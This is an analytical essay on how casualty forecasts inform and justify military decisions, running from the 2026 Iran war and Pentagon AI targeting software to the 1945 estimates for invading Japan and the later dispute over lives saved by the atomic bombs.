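# Casualty forecasts as justification for lethal decisions, and the role of AI advisers

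## What a casualty forecast is, and why lethal decisions rest on one

A casualty forecast is an estimate, made before a military action, of how many people the action will kill or injure. Armed forces use these forecasts to plan, and governments use them to defend what they have done, usually by arguing that holding back would have led to more deaths than the attack did. The most debated example is the set of estimates that American officials made in 1945 for an invasion of Japan, which defenders of the atomic bombings have cited ever since. The law of armed conflict also requires commanders to forecast civilian harm before they attack, and software now helps produce those forecasts.

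A recent example comes from the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. Two days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio explained why the United States had not waited. He said that Israel was going to attack and that Iran would respond by striking American forces, because its field commanders already had their orders. If the United States waited for that strike, he argued, "we would suffer much higher casualties" (ABC News, 2026). In a longer version published by The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, Rubio attributed the assessment to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon.

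Rubio compared two futures, and Israel attacks in both. He left out a third, in which Washington talked Israel out of attacking and casualties might have been lower than in either. Nobody can check the forecast against events, because the United States did not wait. Every claim about lives saved has this problem, because it depends on a counterfactual baseline, which is always an estimate of what would have happened without the action.

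### Forecasts, counts, planning figures and thresholds

People who quarrel over casualty numbers are often holding different kinds of number. An invented landing shows how they come apart.

Suppose a staff forecasts 10,000 casualties among the landing troops. A casualty is a person killed, wounded or missing, so the forecast might break down into 2,000 killed, 7,500 wounded and 500 missing. A minister who announces that the landing will kill 10,000 troops has multiplied the deaths by five, or by four if all the missing turn out to be dead. The same mistake can inflate the number of lives saved by calling off the landing, which would avoid 10,000 casualties but save between 2,000 and 2,500 lives.

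The medical service, meanwhile, orders beds for 12,000 wounded. This is a planning figure, and the people who signed the order need not expect that many. The planners deliberately order more beds than they expect to need, because a shortage can lead to deaths and spare beds waste little. A historian who finds the order decades later and mistakes it for the staff's expectation will overstate the forecast of wounded by 60 per cent.

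Only a count of casualties afterward can show how far off a forecast was, and counts have errors too. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. Iranian authorities have reported between 155 and more than 175 deaths there, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026).

A casualty threshold is a policy rather than a prediction. If the estimated number of civilian deaths is above the threshold, a strike needs a more senior officer's approval or may not go ahead at all. The forecast therefore determines whether these restrictions apply.

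### Input, reason and defence

A number can also be used in three ways. It is an input to a decision if a different number would have led to a different choice. It is a stated reason if officials cite it to a legislature, an ally or the public while the action is under way. It is a later defence if somebody cites it after the deaths to argue that the choice was right. One figure may be used in all three ways, but each use requires different evidence. A transcript is enough to show that an official gave a reason, but showing that a number was an input requires records from before the decision, with some sign of who read them.

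Rubio cited the Pentagon's assessment as a reason at the time, but it is much less clear whether the assessment influenced the decision. Commentary on the legal site Just Security pointed out that President Trump contradicted Rubio's argument a few hours later, and suggested that the argument's real purpose may have been to excuse the decision to bypass Congress. Rubio gave some support to that reading when he predicted blame as well as casualties, saying that if the administration had held back, Congress would have held hearings on why it knew what was coming and did nothing. The assessment could still have been accurate, and Rubio sincere in citing it, even if it was not what moved the people who decided.

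In October 2025, after five American strikes on boats that the US government said were carrying drugs, Trump defended the attacks by saying that every boat destroyed saved 25,000 American lives. Ramirez Uribe (2025), in *Fact-checking Trump's claim*, calculated that five boats would then account for 125,000 deaths, though the whole country had recorded about 73,000 overdose deaths in the year to April 2025. The administration had not said which drugs the boats carried, or how much. Even destroying a boat full of fentanyl would not show how many lives were saved because, as the drug-policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins told the fact-checkers, suppliers partly replace what they lose.

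Trump's claim that each boat destroyed saves 25,000 lives is inconsistent with the overdose data. By 1 December 2026, the campaign had destroyed at least 81 vessels and killed at least 249 people (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249 people*, 2026). At 25,000 lives a boat, it would have saved just over two million Americans. Provisional figures put overdose deaths at 81,313 in 2024 and 69,973 in 2025, a fall of 11,340 (CDC, *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025*, 2026). Deaths were already falling before the first strike, but even if the strikes caused the entire 2025 fall, they would have saved less than half the number of lives Trump claimed for a single boat.

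A figure like this can make a choice of targets acceptable to other people, which scholars call legitimation, but it is unlikely to have guided the choice itself. When Trump said "If you lose three people and save 25,000 people", he left listeners to conclude that the deaths were justified.

### Why the law requires a forecast

Casualty forecasts have a basis in the law of armed conflict, though officials may also seem to use them as cover. The law allows attacks that kill civilians, within limits that depend on what the attacker foresees.

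The central text is Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It forbids an attack "which may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries or damage that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers call this the proportionality rule. *Joint Symposium*, a series on the international-law blog EJIL: Talk!, sets out the wording while introducing a 2018 report on the rule by the London institute Chatham House. The words "expected" and "anticipated" both refer to the future, so the commander has to predict both the harm to civilians and the military gain, then weigh one against the other. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but its military manuals contain an equivalent rule.

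The drafters had good reason to write the rule this way. A commander has to decide before the outcome is known, so a test of outcomes would punish careful officers and clear reckless ones because of luck. Suppose a careful staff expects a strike on an ammunition depot to kill two civilians, but it kills twenty because a bus that nobody could have foreseen pulls up outside. That attack does not break the rule. If another staff expects to kill twenty civilians to destroy one parked lorry and attacks anyway, it breaks the rule even if the street happens to be empty and nobody is killed.

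Even with an acceptable forecast, incidental harm to civilians is lawful only if the attacker also took all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it, according to an expert report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The treaty sets no numerical threshold for "excessive" harm or for how sure an attacker must be, though Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, note that lawyers arguing in the abstract tend to imagine a fixed point at which an attacker is "certain enough".

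The law allows commanders some error in their forecasts, as an older case about buildings rather than lives shows. In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic retreated through the far north of Norway and ordered his troops to destroy houses and facilities across the region, so that the Soviet forces he believed were pursuing him would find no shelter. The pursuit did not come. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that the destruction might well look unnecessary in hindsight. It convicted Rendulic on other charges but acquitted him on this one, because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him at the time.

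The stricter half comes from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal in The Hague, which in 2003 convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges assessed proportionality by asking what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. Honest ignorance therefore gives commanders only limited protection, because courts also consider what they should have known, and an available file they never read may count against them.

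This arrangement gives considerable power to whoever produces the forecast. A commander planning a strike on an apartment block might accept three civilian deaths for the sake of the target, but not thirty. If one analyst estimates three deaths and another estimates thirty, the same strike looks lawful under the first estimate and unlawful under the second. The commander still has to decide what is excessive, and a court can still ask whether it was reasonable to trust the analyst. But the court's question is hard to answer without knowing how often the analyst's earlier estimates came true, which is a matter of calibration.

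A forecast can also be wrong because the information behind it is wrong. At Minab, where the missiles killed at least 165 people, a preliminary American inquiry reportedly traced the strike to outdated records that still listed the school as part of a naval base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* observes that if officers took the school for an unoccupied military building, they could have forecast minimal civilian risk and satisfied the proportionality rule on its face. The legal question would then be whether they had done enough to check what the building was.

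### AI advisers and Project Maven

In these examples, a program may now do part of the analyst's work. An AI adviser is software that uses machine learning to give a person estimates, options or recommendations, and leaves the decision to that person. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Public debate tends to treat both as simply "AI". Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) want to end this habit in *Stop Saying "AI"*, because an objection to one kind of system often doesn't apply to another.

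Militaries have had decision support systems since the 1970s, as Wood and colleagues recount, at first in the form of elaborate decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Machine learning replaced many of these handwritten rules with patterns that the software extracts from data. Software that only advises leaves the decision to a person, so the usual fear about autonomous weapons, that no person decides, does not apply. The worry is instead that the software's framing may displace the person's own judgement, or that the person may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it.

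Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, shows how far an AI adviser's role can expand without the system becoming a weapon. Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work founded it by memo in April 2017. American drones were collecting more video than analysts could watch, and Maven's first task was computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. It began with 38 classes of object, chosen chiefly for the fight against the Islamic State, according to the U.S. Department of War's account from that year. Breaking Defense (2017) correctly reported that Maven was not a machine "with its finger on the launch button", since its output was a label on an image.

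The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies under this programme, merges feeds that used to sit in eight or nine separate systems into one map. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a demonstration that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave in March 2026. A few mouse clicks turn an object on the screen into a detection, which enters a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action and suggests which aircraft or weapon suits the target, and an official picks one. More recently, language models have also been used in this work.

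A system like this can shape a casualty forecast without displaying one. The detection determines what the staff believes is in the building, and the choice of weapon determines how large the blast will be. Hudson similarly argues that the software can direct attention by determining which places rise to the top of a list and which facts never appear.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). At the same event, Stanley credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 342 a day, roughly one every four minutes. Because many teams work in parallel, this rate doesn't show how long anyone looked at a given target, but it gives an idea of how many forecasts people had to make or approve.

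On 9 March 2026, with that war in its second week, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command was already using it. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) includes an interview with a former senior defence official (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders). The official said that, as a programme of record, Maven could in theory go from being software that draws up targets for people to review to being a platform from which the military commands its forces and does its targeting directly.

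## How the 1945 invasion estimates were made and who saw them

In June 1945 President Harry Truman asked how many Americans would be killed or wounded in an invasion of Japan. Within a week three military staffs had produced estimates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, briefed Truman on 18 June but did not give him any of these estimates.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Directive for Operation "Olympic"* (1945), issued on 25 May, had already ordered a landing on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, for 1 November. The Chiefs planned a second landing, on the Tokyo Plain, for 1 March 1946. Truman had been in office only since April and had apparently not reviewed the order.

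### Leahy's request and the committee's table

On 14 June Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, told the Joint Chiefs that the President would meet them in four days. To help him decide how to defeat Japan, Truman wanted two forecasts of time and losses, one for an invasion and one for blockade and bombing alone. Leahy wrote that Truman would decide "with the purpose of economizing to the maximum extent possible" in American lives, and that he cared comparatively little about time or money.

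The CIA's *The Final Months of the War With Japan*, by Douglas MacEachin, the agency's former deputy director for intelligence, describes a telephone call the planners made that day about the request. Admiral Donald Duncan, a senior Navy planner, found Leahy's wording "a little disturbing" because a firm directive already existed and it was late to be making decisions. General George Lincoln, his Army counterpart, agreed that the Kyushu landing was already settled. The men preparing Truman's figures thought the strategy had been chosen, although he believed he was about to choose it.

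The Joint War Plans Committee, a group of officers who wrote plans for the Chiefs, drafted *Details of the Campaign Against Japan* (15 June 1945). In it, they warned that nobody could estimate the casualties accurately. They could not tell whether the Japanese would resist as they were on Okinawa, where fighting continued, or as they had on Leyte in the Philippines. They then gave an "educated guess" for three possible campaigns.

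| Campaign | Killed | Wounded | Missing | Total casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Kyushu, then the Tokyo Plain | 40,000 | 150,000 | 3,500 | 193,500 |
| Southern Kyushu, then north-western Kyushu | 25,000 | 105,000 | 2,500 | 132,500 |
| Southern Kyushu, north-western Kyushu, then the Tokyo Plain | 46,000 | 170,000 | 4,000 | 220,000 |

The lowest casualty forecast was for a campaign in which Japan surrendered before anyone landed near Tokyo, and the committee called that "a pure gamble". Even the highest forecast was 46,000 deaths, or 50,000 if all the missing had died. The officers did not show the loss rate they had used or the number of troops they had applied it to.

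They gave no separate figure for southern Kyushu, the only landing the Chiefs had ordered, but it can be worked out by subtraction. The third campaign adds only the Tokyo landing to the second, so that landing accounts for 87,500 casualties. Subtracting those from the first campaign's total leaves 106,000 for southern Kyushu, including 19,000 killed. MacEachin cautions that the result is rough, because casualties in each landing would depend on what came before it.

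The committee gave no casualty figure for blockade and bombing because it could not predict when Japan would surrender. That was a fair reason, but a president trying to save lives needs a forecast for each option, and Truman had no estimate to compare with the one for invasion.

Copies of the draft went to four senior planners and two secretariats. On 16 June the planners sent the Chiefs a revised version, from which they had cut the casualty table and the statement that the Kyushu operation would involve 766,700 Americans. In the draft, the committee had objected that blockade would mean a long war, during which other countries would be rebuilding their economies. The planners replaced this political objection with the claim that blockade would mean a "longer and probably more costly war", but they had no estimate to show that it would be more costly.

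### MacArthur's figures and Marshall's second cable

Meanwhile General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had cabled General Douglas MacArthur, who was to command the landing, to ask what battle casualties he was assuming for the first 90 days. MacArthur's staff replied with 50,800 for the first 30 days and 105,050 for the full 90, for southern Kyushu alone. They expected another 12,600 non-battle casualties.

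Marshall cabled again, stressing how worried Truman was about casualties and asking whether the staff had produced these numbers only to plan medical care or really expected such losses. The question was reasonable, since a planning figure is not a forecast. But it was also leading, and many readers of the cable have taken it as a hint that the numbers were unwelcome.

MacArthur described the figures as cautious estimates for logistics and said that actual losses would probably be far lower, without saying how much lower. In his reply, which Marshall read to Truman, he recommended invading Kyushu as the most economical operation possible "in effort and lives".

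The Joint War Plans Committee's table implies 106,000 for the same part of Kyushu, within one per cent of MacArthur's total of 105,050. The staff of Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, expected 49,000 casualties in the first 30 days, against MacArthur's 50,800. MacArthur's staff may well have padded the numbers, but unless all three staffs did so by about the same amount, his total was close to what American planners expected. The agreement is weaker evidence that the total was right, because the committee and MacArthur's staff relied on much the same forecast of Japanese strength, which soon proved wrong.

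### The meeting of 18 June

The Joint Chiefs' secretary, McFarland (1945), recorded the briefing in *Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House*. Marshall read out a digest prepared by General John Hull, the Army's director of operations. He began the part on casualties by explaining that experience in the Pacific had varied so much that it was "considered wrong to give any estimate in numbers".

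A table of past battles followed. It listed American casualties of 17,000 on Leyte and 31,000 on Luzon, both in the Philippines, 20,000 on Iwo Jima, 41,700 so far on Okinawa, and 42,000 in the first 30 days in Normandy. For the Pacific battles, it also gave the number of Japanese killed and captured, which ranged from five for every American casualty on Luzon to only 1.25 on Iwo Jima.

Marshall then read a figure for MacArthur's operations since March 1944, in which 22 Japanese had died for every American killed. This ratio was more than four times as favorable as the one for Luzon, but much of the difference arose because it counted only Americans who were killed, while the table also included the wounded and missing.

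Marshall then read that there was "reason to believe" casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu should not exceed those on Luzon, which were 31,000. This was less optimistic than it may sound, since the fighting on Luzon had lasted more than five months. Even so, MacArthur's staff had just told Marshall to expect 50,800 casualties in those 30 days, almost two-thirds more. Another draft in the papers of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was more careful, limiting the comparison to ground forces and predicting losses "on the order of" Luzon's, rather than no higher than Luzon's as in Hull's digest.

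MacEachin suspects that the staff estimates disappeared because the planners feared Truman's reaction. A kinder explanation is that they distrusted their own guess and did not want a president to rely on it. I would find that easier to accept if the briefing had contained no forecast, but it still included the lowest one available.

 The digest went straight on to warn that irresolution among leaders could spread to their subordinates.

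Leahy was not satisfied, and he reminded the meeting that Truman wanted to know how many casualties to expect on Kyushu and whether the country could accept them. He said the troops on Okinawa had suffered 35 per cent casualties and that applying this percentage to the Kyushu force would give a good estimate, so he asked how large the force would be. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, objected that Okinawa had allowed only a frontal assault, while on Kyushu the Americans would land in three places and have room to manoeuvre. He expected losses somewhere between those on Luzon and Okinawa. Marshall answered Leahy's question with 766,700, the number that the planners had cut, but according to the minutes nobody applied the 35 per cent to it.

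No one gave a casualty forecast for blockade and bombing either. Marshall argued that air power alone had not defeated Germany. General Ira Eaker, speaking for the air forces, said that air crews were suffering casualties of about 30 per cent a month and that such losses always fell once ground troops joined in. Leahy raised the possibility of no longer insisting on unconditional surrender, because he feared that the demand would make the Japanese desperate and increase American casualties. Truman replied that he had left Congress free to act, but that he could not change public opinion on the matter now. The discussion, like Rubio's comparison in 2026, included no casualty estimate for a change of policy that might have made the fighting unnecessary.

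Truman approved the Kyushu landing and postponed the decision on a landing near Tokyo. He said he had hoped to prevent "an Okinawa from one end of Japan to the other", so he clearly expected heavy losses even without a total. Concern about casualties shaped the whole meeting, but Truman could not have used the staff estimates in his decision if he never heard them.

Two days later King called the casualty paragraph in the Chiefs' memorandum unsatisfactory. He cited Nimitz's 49,000 and wrote that the Chiefs would have to give an estimate. The State Department's editors, who later published the minutes, believed that the memorandum never reached the President. According to the CIA study, an agreed version went into the background papers for the Potsdam conference in July, with an updated table of past battles. Neither account suggests that Truman saw the committee's table of 15 June.

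### What Leahy's percentage would have given

A forecast based on past cases depends heavily on which cases the forecaster chooses (the reference class) and, if it uses a percentage, on the number of people the percentage applies to (the denominator). The participants in the meeting had not settled on either.

| Past battle | How it is applied to Kyushu | American casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Luzon | Campaign total, as a ceiling for the first 30 days | 31,000 |
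| Okinawa | 35 per cent of 190,000 combat troops | 66,500 |
| Okinawa | 35 per cent of about 350,000 troops to be landed | 122,500 |
| Okinawa | 35 per cent of all 766,700 personnel | 268,345 |

Leahy wrote in his diary that Marshall expected no more than 63,000 casualties among 190,000 combat troops, though the minutes contain neither number. The three forecasts based on Okinawa use the same percentage, but the highest is four times the lowest.

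Leahy's 35 per cent seems to describe losses relative to the force that made the initial landing on Okinawa. That force numbered roughly 100,000, and ground casualties stood at 34,000, which is 35 per cent of about 97,000. The 766,700 included the personnel of 40 air groups, many of whom would have worked on airfields well behind the fighting. Applying the Okinawa rate to the whole 766,700 therefore probably gives too high a total, even if Kyushu had been just as bloody. The troops to be landed are a better match, and applying the rate to them gives 122,500 casualties, not far from the staff estimates of about 105,000.

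Choosing the reference class is harder, because both admirals had reasonable arguments. Leahy expected the Japanese to fight as they had on Okinawa, and King expected the terrain to give the Americans more options. A strategy paper that the Chiefs had considered in April put casualties at 7.45 per thousand men per day in Pacific landings, but only 2.16 in the long land campaigns in Europe. If all 766,700 people had spent 90 days on Kyushu, the Pacific rate would give about 514,000 casualties and the European rate about 149,000. Both totals are too high, since many people would have arrived late or never come near the front, but the difference between them is due entirely to the choice of past cases.

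### Higher figures and their purposes

Much larger estimates, made for other reasons, were also circulating. In August 1944, planners for the Joint Chiefs used the ratio of deaths on Saipan, a Pacific island where about one American had died for every seven Japanese. At that ratio, they wrote, half a million Americans might die destroying the forces that Japan could use to defend its home islands. The estimate implies a defending force of some 3.5 million soldiers, all of whom the Americans would have to kill. It conveyed the scale of the task before the Chiefs had ordered any landing in Japan.

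The Army also had to decide how many men to draft and train. Early in 1945, its manpower planners allowed for roughly 720,000 replacements for the dead and the evacuated wounded up to the end of 1946. This planning figure covered the rest of the war against Japan, which might involve several campaigns, so it was not a forecast of deaths in one invasion.

In a May 1945 memorandum, former president Herbert Hoover urged Truman to avoid an invasion by offering Japan terms, and argued that peace could save between 500,000 and a million American lives. He did not show how he had reached that range. Truman passed the memorandum to his advisers, and in June General Thomas Handy, Marshall's deputy, dismissed a loss of 500,000 lives as "entirely too high". Similar numbers became better known after the war as a defence of the atomic bombings.

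The highest figures came from William Shockley, a physicist advising the War Department who later shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor. In a paper of 21 July he proposed a study of whether nations at war hold out as stubbornly as their soldiers do in battle. If they did, he reasoned, the United States might have to kill between five and ten million Japanese and suffer 1.7 to 4 million casualties, including 400,000 to 800,000 dead. Both ends of his range work out to 12.5 Japanese deaths for each American one. Shockley gave the forecast to explain why the question deserved research, and it depended on an answer he did not yet have. There is no evidence that Truman saw the paper.

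### The defenders on Kyushu

The June estimates for Kyushu also depended on how many Japanese would be defending the island. Since mid-1944 American intelligence had predicted six combat divisions and two depot divisions, which trained and supplied replacements. With naval and air personnel, that came to about 350,000 men by November 1945. A May report put the total at 390,000, but Marshall gave Truman the usual 350,000. He added that the Americans expected to destroy all communications with Kyushu, which would make it hard to reinforce.

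Meanwhile, American codebreakers were reading Japanese military messages, and their estimate of the garrison rose from 246,000 in mid-May to 300,000 two days before the White House meeting and 375,000 by mid-July. The July figure was already above Marshall's forecast for November. Analysts reported three more divisions on 21 July, and by 2 August their estimate had reached 534,000, which was 53 per cent above his forecast.

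The forecast had been wrong for longer than analysts realised. They later learned that two of the divisions they had found after the meeting had been on Kyushu since early May. According to the CIA study, the island already held as many divisions on 18 June as Marshall was predicting for November. Intercepts had earlier revealed one army headquarters in the north of Kyushu and another in the south. Analysts took this as support for their forecast of six divisions, because a Japanese army normally controlled three. They had not foreseen how many new divisions Japan would create, or how easily it would move troops to the island despite American air attacks.

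The ratios Marshall had read to Truman give a rough idea of the casualties this implied. If the Americans had to kill or capture all 350,000 defenders, they would suffer 70,000 casualties at the Luzon ratio and 175,000 at the Okinawa ratio. With 534,000 defenders, the totals rise to 106,800 and 267,000. The Americans planned to occupy only part of the island, so they might not have had to fight everyone on it. But most of the reinforcements had gone to the south, where the Americans planned to land.

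It is unclear how much of this reached Truman. At Potsdam on 24 July, Marshall told the Allied military chiefs that Japan had about 500,000 troops on Kyushu and nearby islands. The surviving records of Truman's talks with his own advisers there do not mention the build-up.

In the Pacific, MacArthur's intelligence chief, General Charles Willoughby, warned on 29 July that the Americans might end up attacking at a ratio of one to one, which was "not the recipe for victory". On 4 August the Joint War Plans Committee recommended planning for other landing sites. When Marshall asked MacArthur about the alternatives, MacArthur replied that he did not believe the reports of a build-up. He said intelligence had predicted build-ups before his earlier landings and had been wrong every time. But MacEachin found that when assessments based on intercepts had erred during MacArthur's campaigns, they had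 tended to be too low.

By the end of the war American intelligence had again underestimated the Japanese force on Kyushu, putting it at 600,000 troops when Japanese records showed 900,000 assigned to the island's defence. The Joint Chiefs had been due to discuss whether to land somewhere else, but the atomic bombings and Japan's surrender came first. MacEachin found no record that anyone had recalculated the casualties for the larger garrison.

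## Lives saved by the atomic bomb: the dispute over the number

American bombers destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered within a week. The invasion of Kyushu never took place, so the accuracy of the June estimates is unknown. Over the next ten years, the public figure for American lives saved by the bombs grew from "thousands and thousands" to half a million. Since the 1980s historians have argued over whether anyone in Truman's government believed the larger number before Hiroshima.

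### How the public figure grew

Truman made the first and smallest claim in a radio address on 9 August, when he said he had used the bomb "to save the lives of thousands and thousands of young Americans", as The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima at 60* recounts. Winston Churchill, by then leader of the opposition in Britain, soon claimed that the bombs had saved 1.2 million Allied lives, a million of them American. According to The New Atlantis' *Why Were They Dropped?*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project that built the bombs, thought this somewhat high and guessed just under a million. In December Truman drafted remarks for a dinner of Washington journalists, which Unredacted (2017) reproduces. He wrote that the lives of a quarter of a million Americans, "the flower of our young manhood", were worth two Japanese cities.

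The best-known figure appeared in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947, in an article under the name of Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War. James Conant, the president of Harvard, had helped to oversee the bomb project, and he commissioned the article because he worried that Americans were starting to doubt the decision to use the bomb. According to History News Network, McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's assistant, wrote most of it, and Groves and other officials edited the draft.

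Stimson (1947) wrote in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* that the invasion plans, if carried through to the end, might "cost over a million casualties, to American forces alone". He expected the major fighting to last until late 1946 at the earliest. He introduced the figure with "I was informed" and did not say by whom.

Stimson's figure of a million was for casualties, which include the wounded and missing as well as the dead. In the Joint War Plans Committee's table of June 1945, about 21 per cent of casualties were deaths. At that rate, a million casualties would include roughly 210,000 deaths, which is fairly close to Truman's figure of a quarter of a million and less than half the number he settled on later.

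In December 1952 James Cate, who was co-editing a history of the Army Air Forces, asked Truman about the decision to use the bomb. Truman replied the next month that General Marshall had told him at Potsdam that an invasion would cause at least 250,000 casualties and perhaps a million (Truman, 1953, *Truman's Reflections on the Atomic Bombings*). Truman's draft had given only the lower number, and his staff added the million so that the letter would not contradict Stimson. Two years later, Truman's memoirs gave Marshall's forecast as "half a million American lives".

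| Date | Speaker | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Truman, on the radio | "thousands and thousands" | American lives |
| August 1945 | Churchill | 1,200,000 | Allied lives |
| December 1945 | Truman, draft speech | 250,000 | Young American men, apparently killed |
| February 1947 | Stimson | over 1,000,000 | American casualties |
| January 1953 | Truman, letter to Cate | 250,000 to 1,000,000 | American casualties |
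| 1955 | Truman, memoirs | 500,000 | American lives |

In 1945, Truman seems to have used the figure of a quarter of a million to mean deaths. By 1953 he used it to mean casualties, of whom perhaps 52,000 would have died. His figure of half a million also shifted between deaths and casualties. DeSantis (1985), in *A Momentous Rush to Judgment*, quotes him as saying "We faced half a million casualties", whereas his memoirs refer to half a million lives. Later writers have also misreported the estimates. The Wilson Quarterly describes the figure in the memoirs as dead and wounded. The Association for Asian Studies' *Historical Inquiry and the Public Memory* calls Stimson's estimate vastly inflated but reports it as half a million casualties, about half the number he wrote.

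### The critics and their documents

Rufus Miles, a retired federal official, called the figure of half a million a "strange myth" in the journal *International Security* in 1985. He concluded that the bombs had probably prevented no more than 20,000 American deaths. The Stanford historian Barton Bernstein followed in 1986 with an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It relied on the committee's table of 15 June, whose highest forecast was 46,000 killed, and on MacArthur's assurance to Marshall that he expected lower losses than his staff had listed.

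Emery and Pluff report in *What “Oppenheimer” Misses About The Decision to Drop the Bomb* that Bernstein concluded no American military planner in 1945 would have put the number of lives saved above 200,000. This conclusion applies only to 1945, because in August 1944 planners for the Joint Chiefs had written of half a million American deaths. Bernstein later argued, in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 1999, that Truman and his helpers had constructed the half-million figure after the war.

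John Ray Skates, a historian who had worked at the Army's Center of Military History, studied the invasion plans in a 1994 book. He estimated that invading Kyushu would have caused 60,000 to 75,000 casualties, with no more than 20,000 killed, and thought Japan would have surrendered before anyone landed near Tokyo. One of his sources was a postwar War Department study by Colonel Riley Ennis, who put the Kyushu casualties at 75,000 to 100,000. Giangreco objects in *The Devil Was in the Details* (1995) that Skates lowered this range without showing how. The objection is reasonable, although Ennis's numbers are also far below Truman's.

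Critics have sometimes chosen their comparisons badly. Emery and Pluff write that the military estimates presented to Truman were below 31,000 killed, wounded or missing, and compare this with his figure of half a million killed. But the 31,000 covered the first 30 days of one landing, while Truman's figure was for defeating Japan. Emery and Pluff also place the June papers around the date of the first atomic test, 16 July. By then codebreakers had already found more troops on Kyushu than Marshall had predicted for November.

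### The defenders' reply

D. M. Giangreco, an editor at the Army journal *Military Review*, has done the most to defend the higher numbers. In his 1995 reply to Skates, he argued that Marshall did not have to treat MacArthur's estimate as final. By July 1945 total American casualties in the war were approaching 1,230,000, most of them from the previous year, and casualties in Pacific battles kept exceeding planners' forecasts. Giangreco imagined Truman, a former artillery officer, asking Marshall at Potsdam what he really thought. Such a private conversation could have happened, and it would explain why nobody has found a document, but the only evidence for it would be Truman's recollection eight years later, which his staff edited.

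In 1997 Giangreco turned to papers that the critics had mostly overlooked, including the Army's manpower and medical plans. Defenders have also pointed to the nearly 500,000 Purple Hearts made during the war, the medal for Americans killed or wounded by an enemy. American Heritage's *Too Many Purple Hearts* argues that officials could not have ordered them casually, because the medals required scarce metal and skilled workers, and that the orders were based on loss ratios from recent fighting. The orders are good evidence that the services were preparing for very heavy losses, but they don't show that the services expected half a million deaths, since most Purple Hearts go to the wounded and the number ordered was a planning figure.

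Other defenders put less weight on the invasion estimates. Robert Maddox, Robert Newman and Robert Ferrell, who edited Truman's private papers, rejected the claim that Japan was about to surrender, because the officials who wanted peace did not control the government. Richard Frank's 1999 book *Downfall* used intercepted messages and Japanese records to argue that the government had not decided to surrender before Hiroshima. If that is right, Truman could reasonably have feared an invasion, even if the half-million figure was invented later.

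### Whether Truman saw Hoover's figure

The strongest documentary evidence for the half-million figure is a May 1945 memorandum in which Hoover warned of 500,000 to a million American deaths. The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited* notes that Bernstein had found no proof that Truman saw it. Giangreco published proof that he had in the *Pacific Historical Review* in 2003.

History News Network's *President Truman and the Atom Bomb Decision* describes what Truman did with Hoover's memorandum. He wrote "From Herbert Hoover" across the top and sent it to Fred Vinson, who ran the office for war mobilisation, on about 4 June. At Vinson's suggestion, he sent copies to Stimson, Acting Secretary of State Joseph Grew and former Secretary of State Cordell Hull, and asked each for a written analysis. Hull called the memorandum an "appeasement proposal". Grew replied that prolonging the war would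 cost many lives. Hull, Grew and Vinson did not question the casualty figure. On 14 June, the day after the last of these replies arrived, Leahy summoned the Joint Chiefs to discuss losses. Ferrell concluded that Truman "was exercised about the 500,000 figure, no doubt about that".

Giangreco has answered the question of whether Truman saw the memorandum, but whether he believed the number is harder to say. Truman's advisers were answering Hoover's proposal to offer Japan terms, so their silence about one of its figures is weak evidence that they accepted that figure. The Army staff did discuss the figure and called it "entirely too high", but Giangreco and Bernstein disagree about what the phrase refers to. Giangreco reads it as an objection to Hoover's upper figure of a million, and stresses that the staff underlined the words "under the present plan of campaign", as if to warn that the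 plan might change. Bernstein, in a passage quoted by Mises Wire, reads it as an objection to half a million deaths. Bernstein's reading is better, since 500,000 is the loss that the Army's reply mentions.

Giangreco also thinks that the men at the White House on 18 June could work out what Leahy's 35 per cent meant for 766,700 troops, and perhaps some of them did. Admiral King disputed Leahy's comparison with Okinawa at the meeting, although The Wilson Quarterly's summary of Giangreco's argument says that nobody did.

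### Walker's middle position and Wellerstein's challenge

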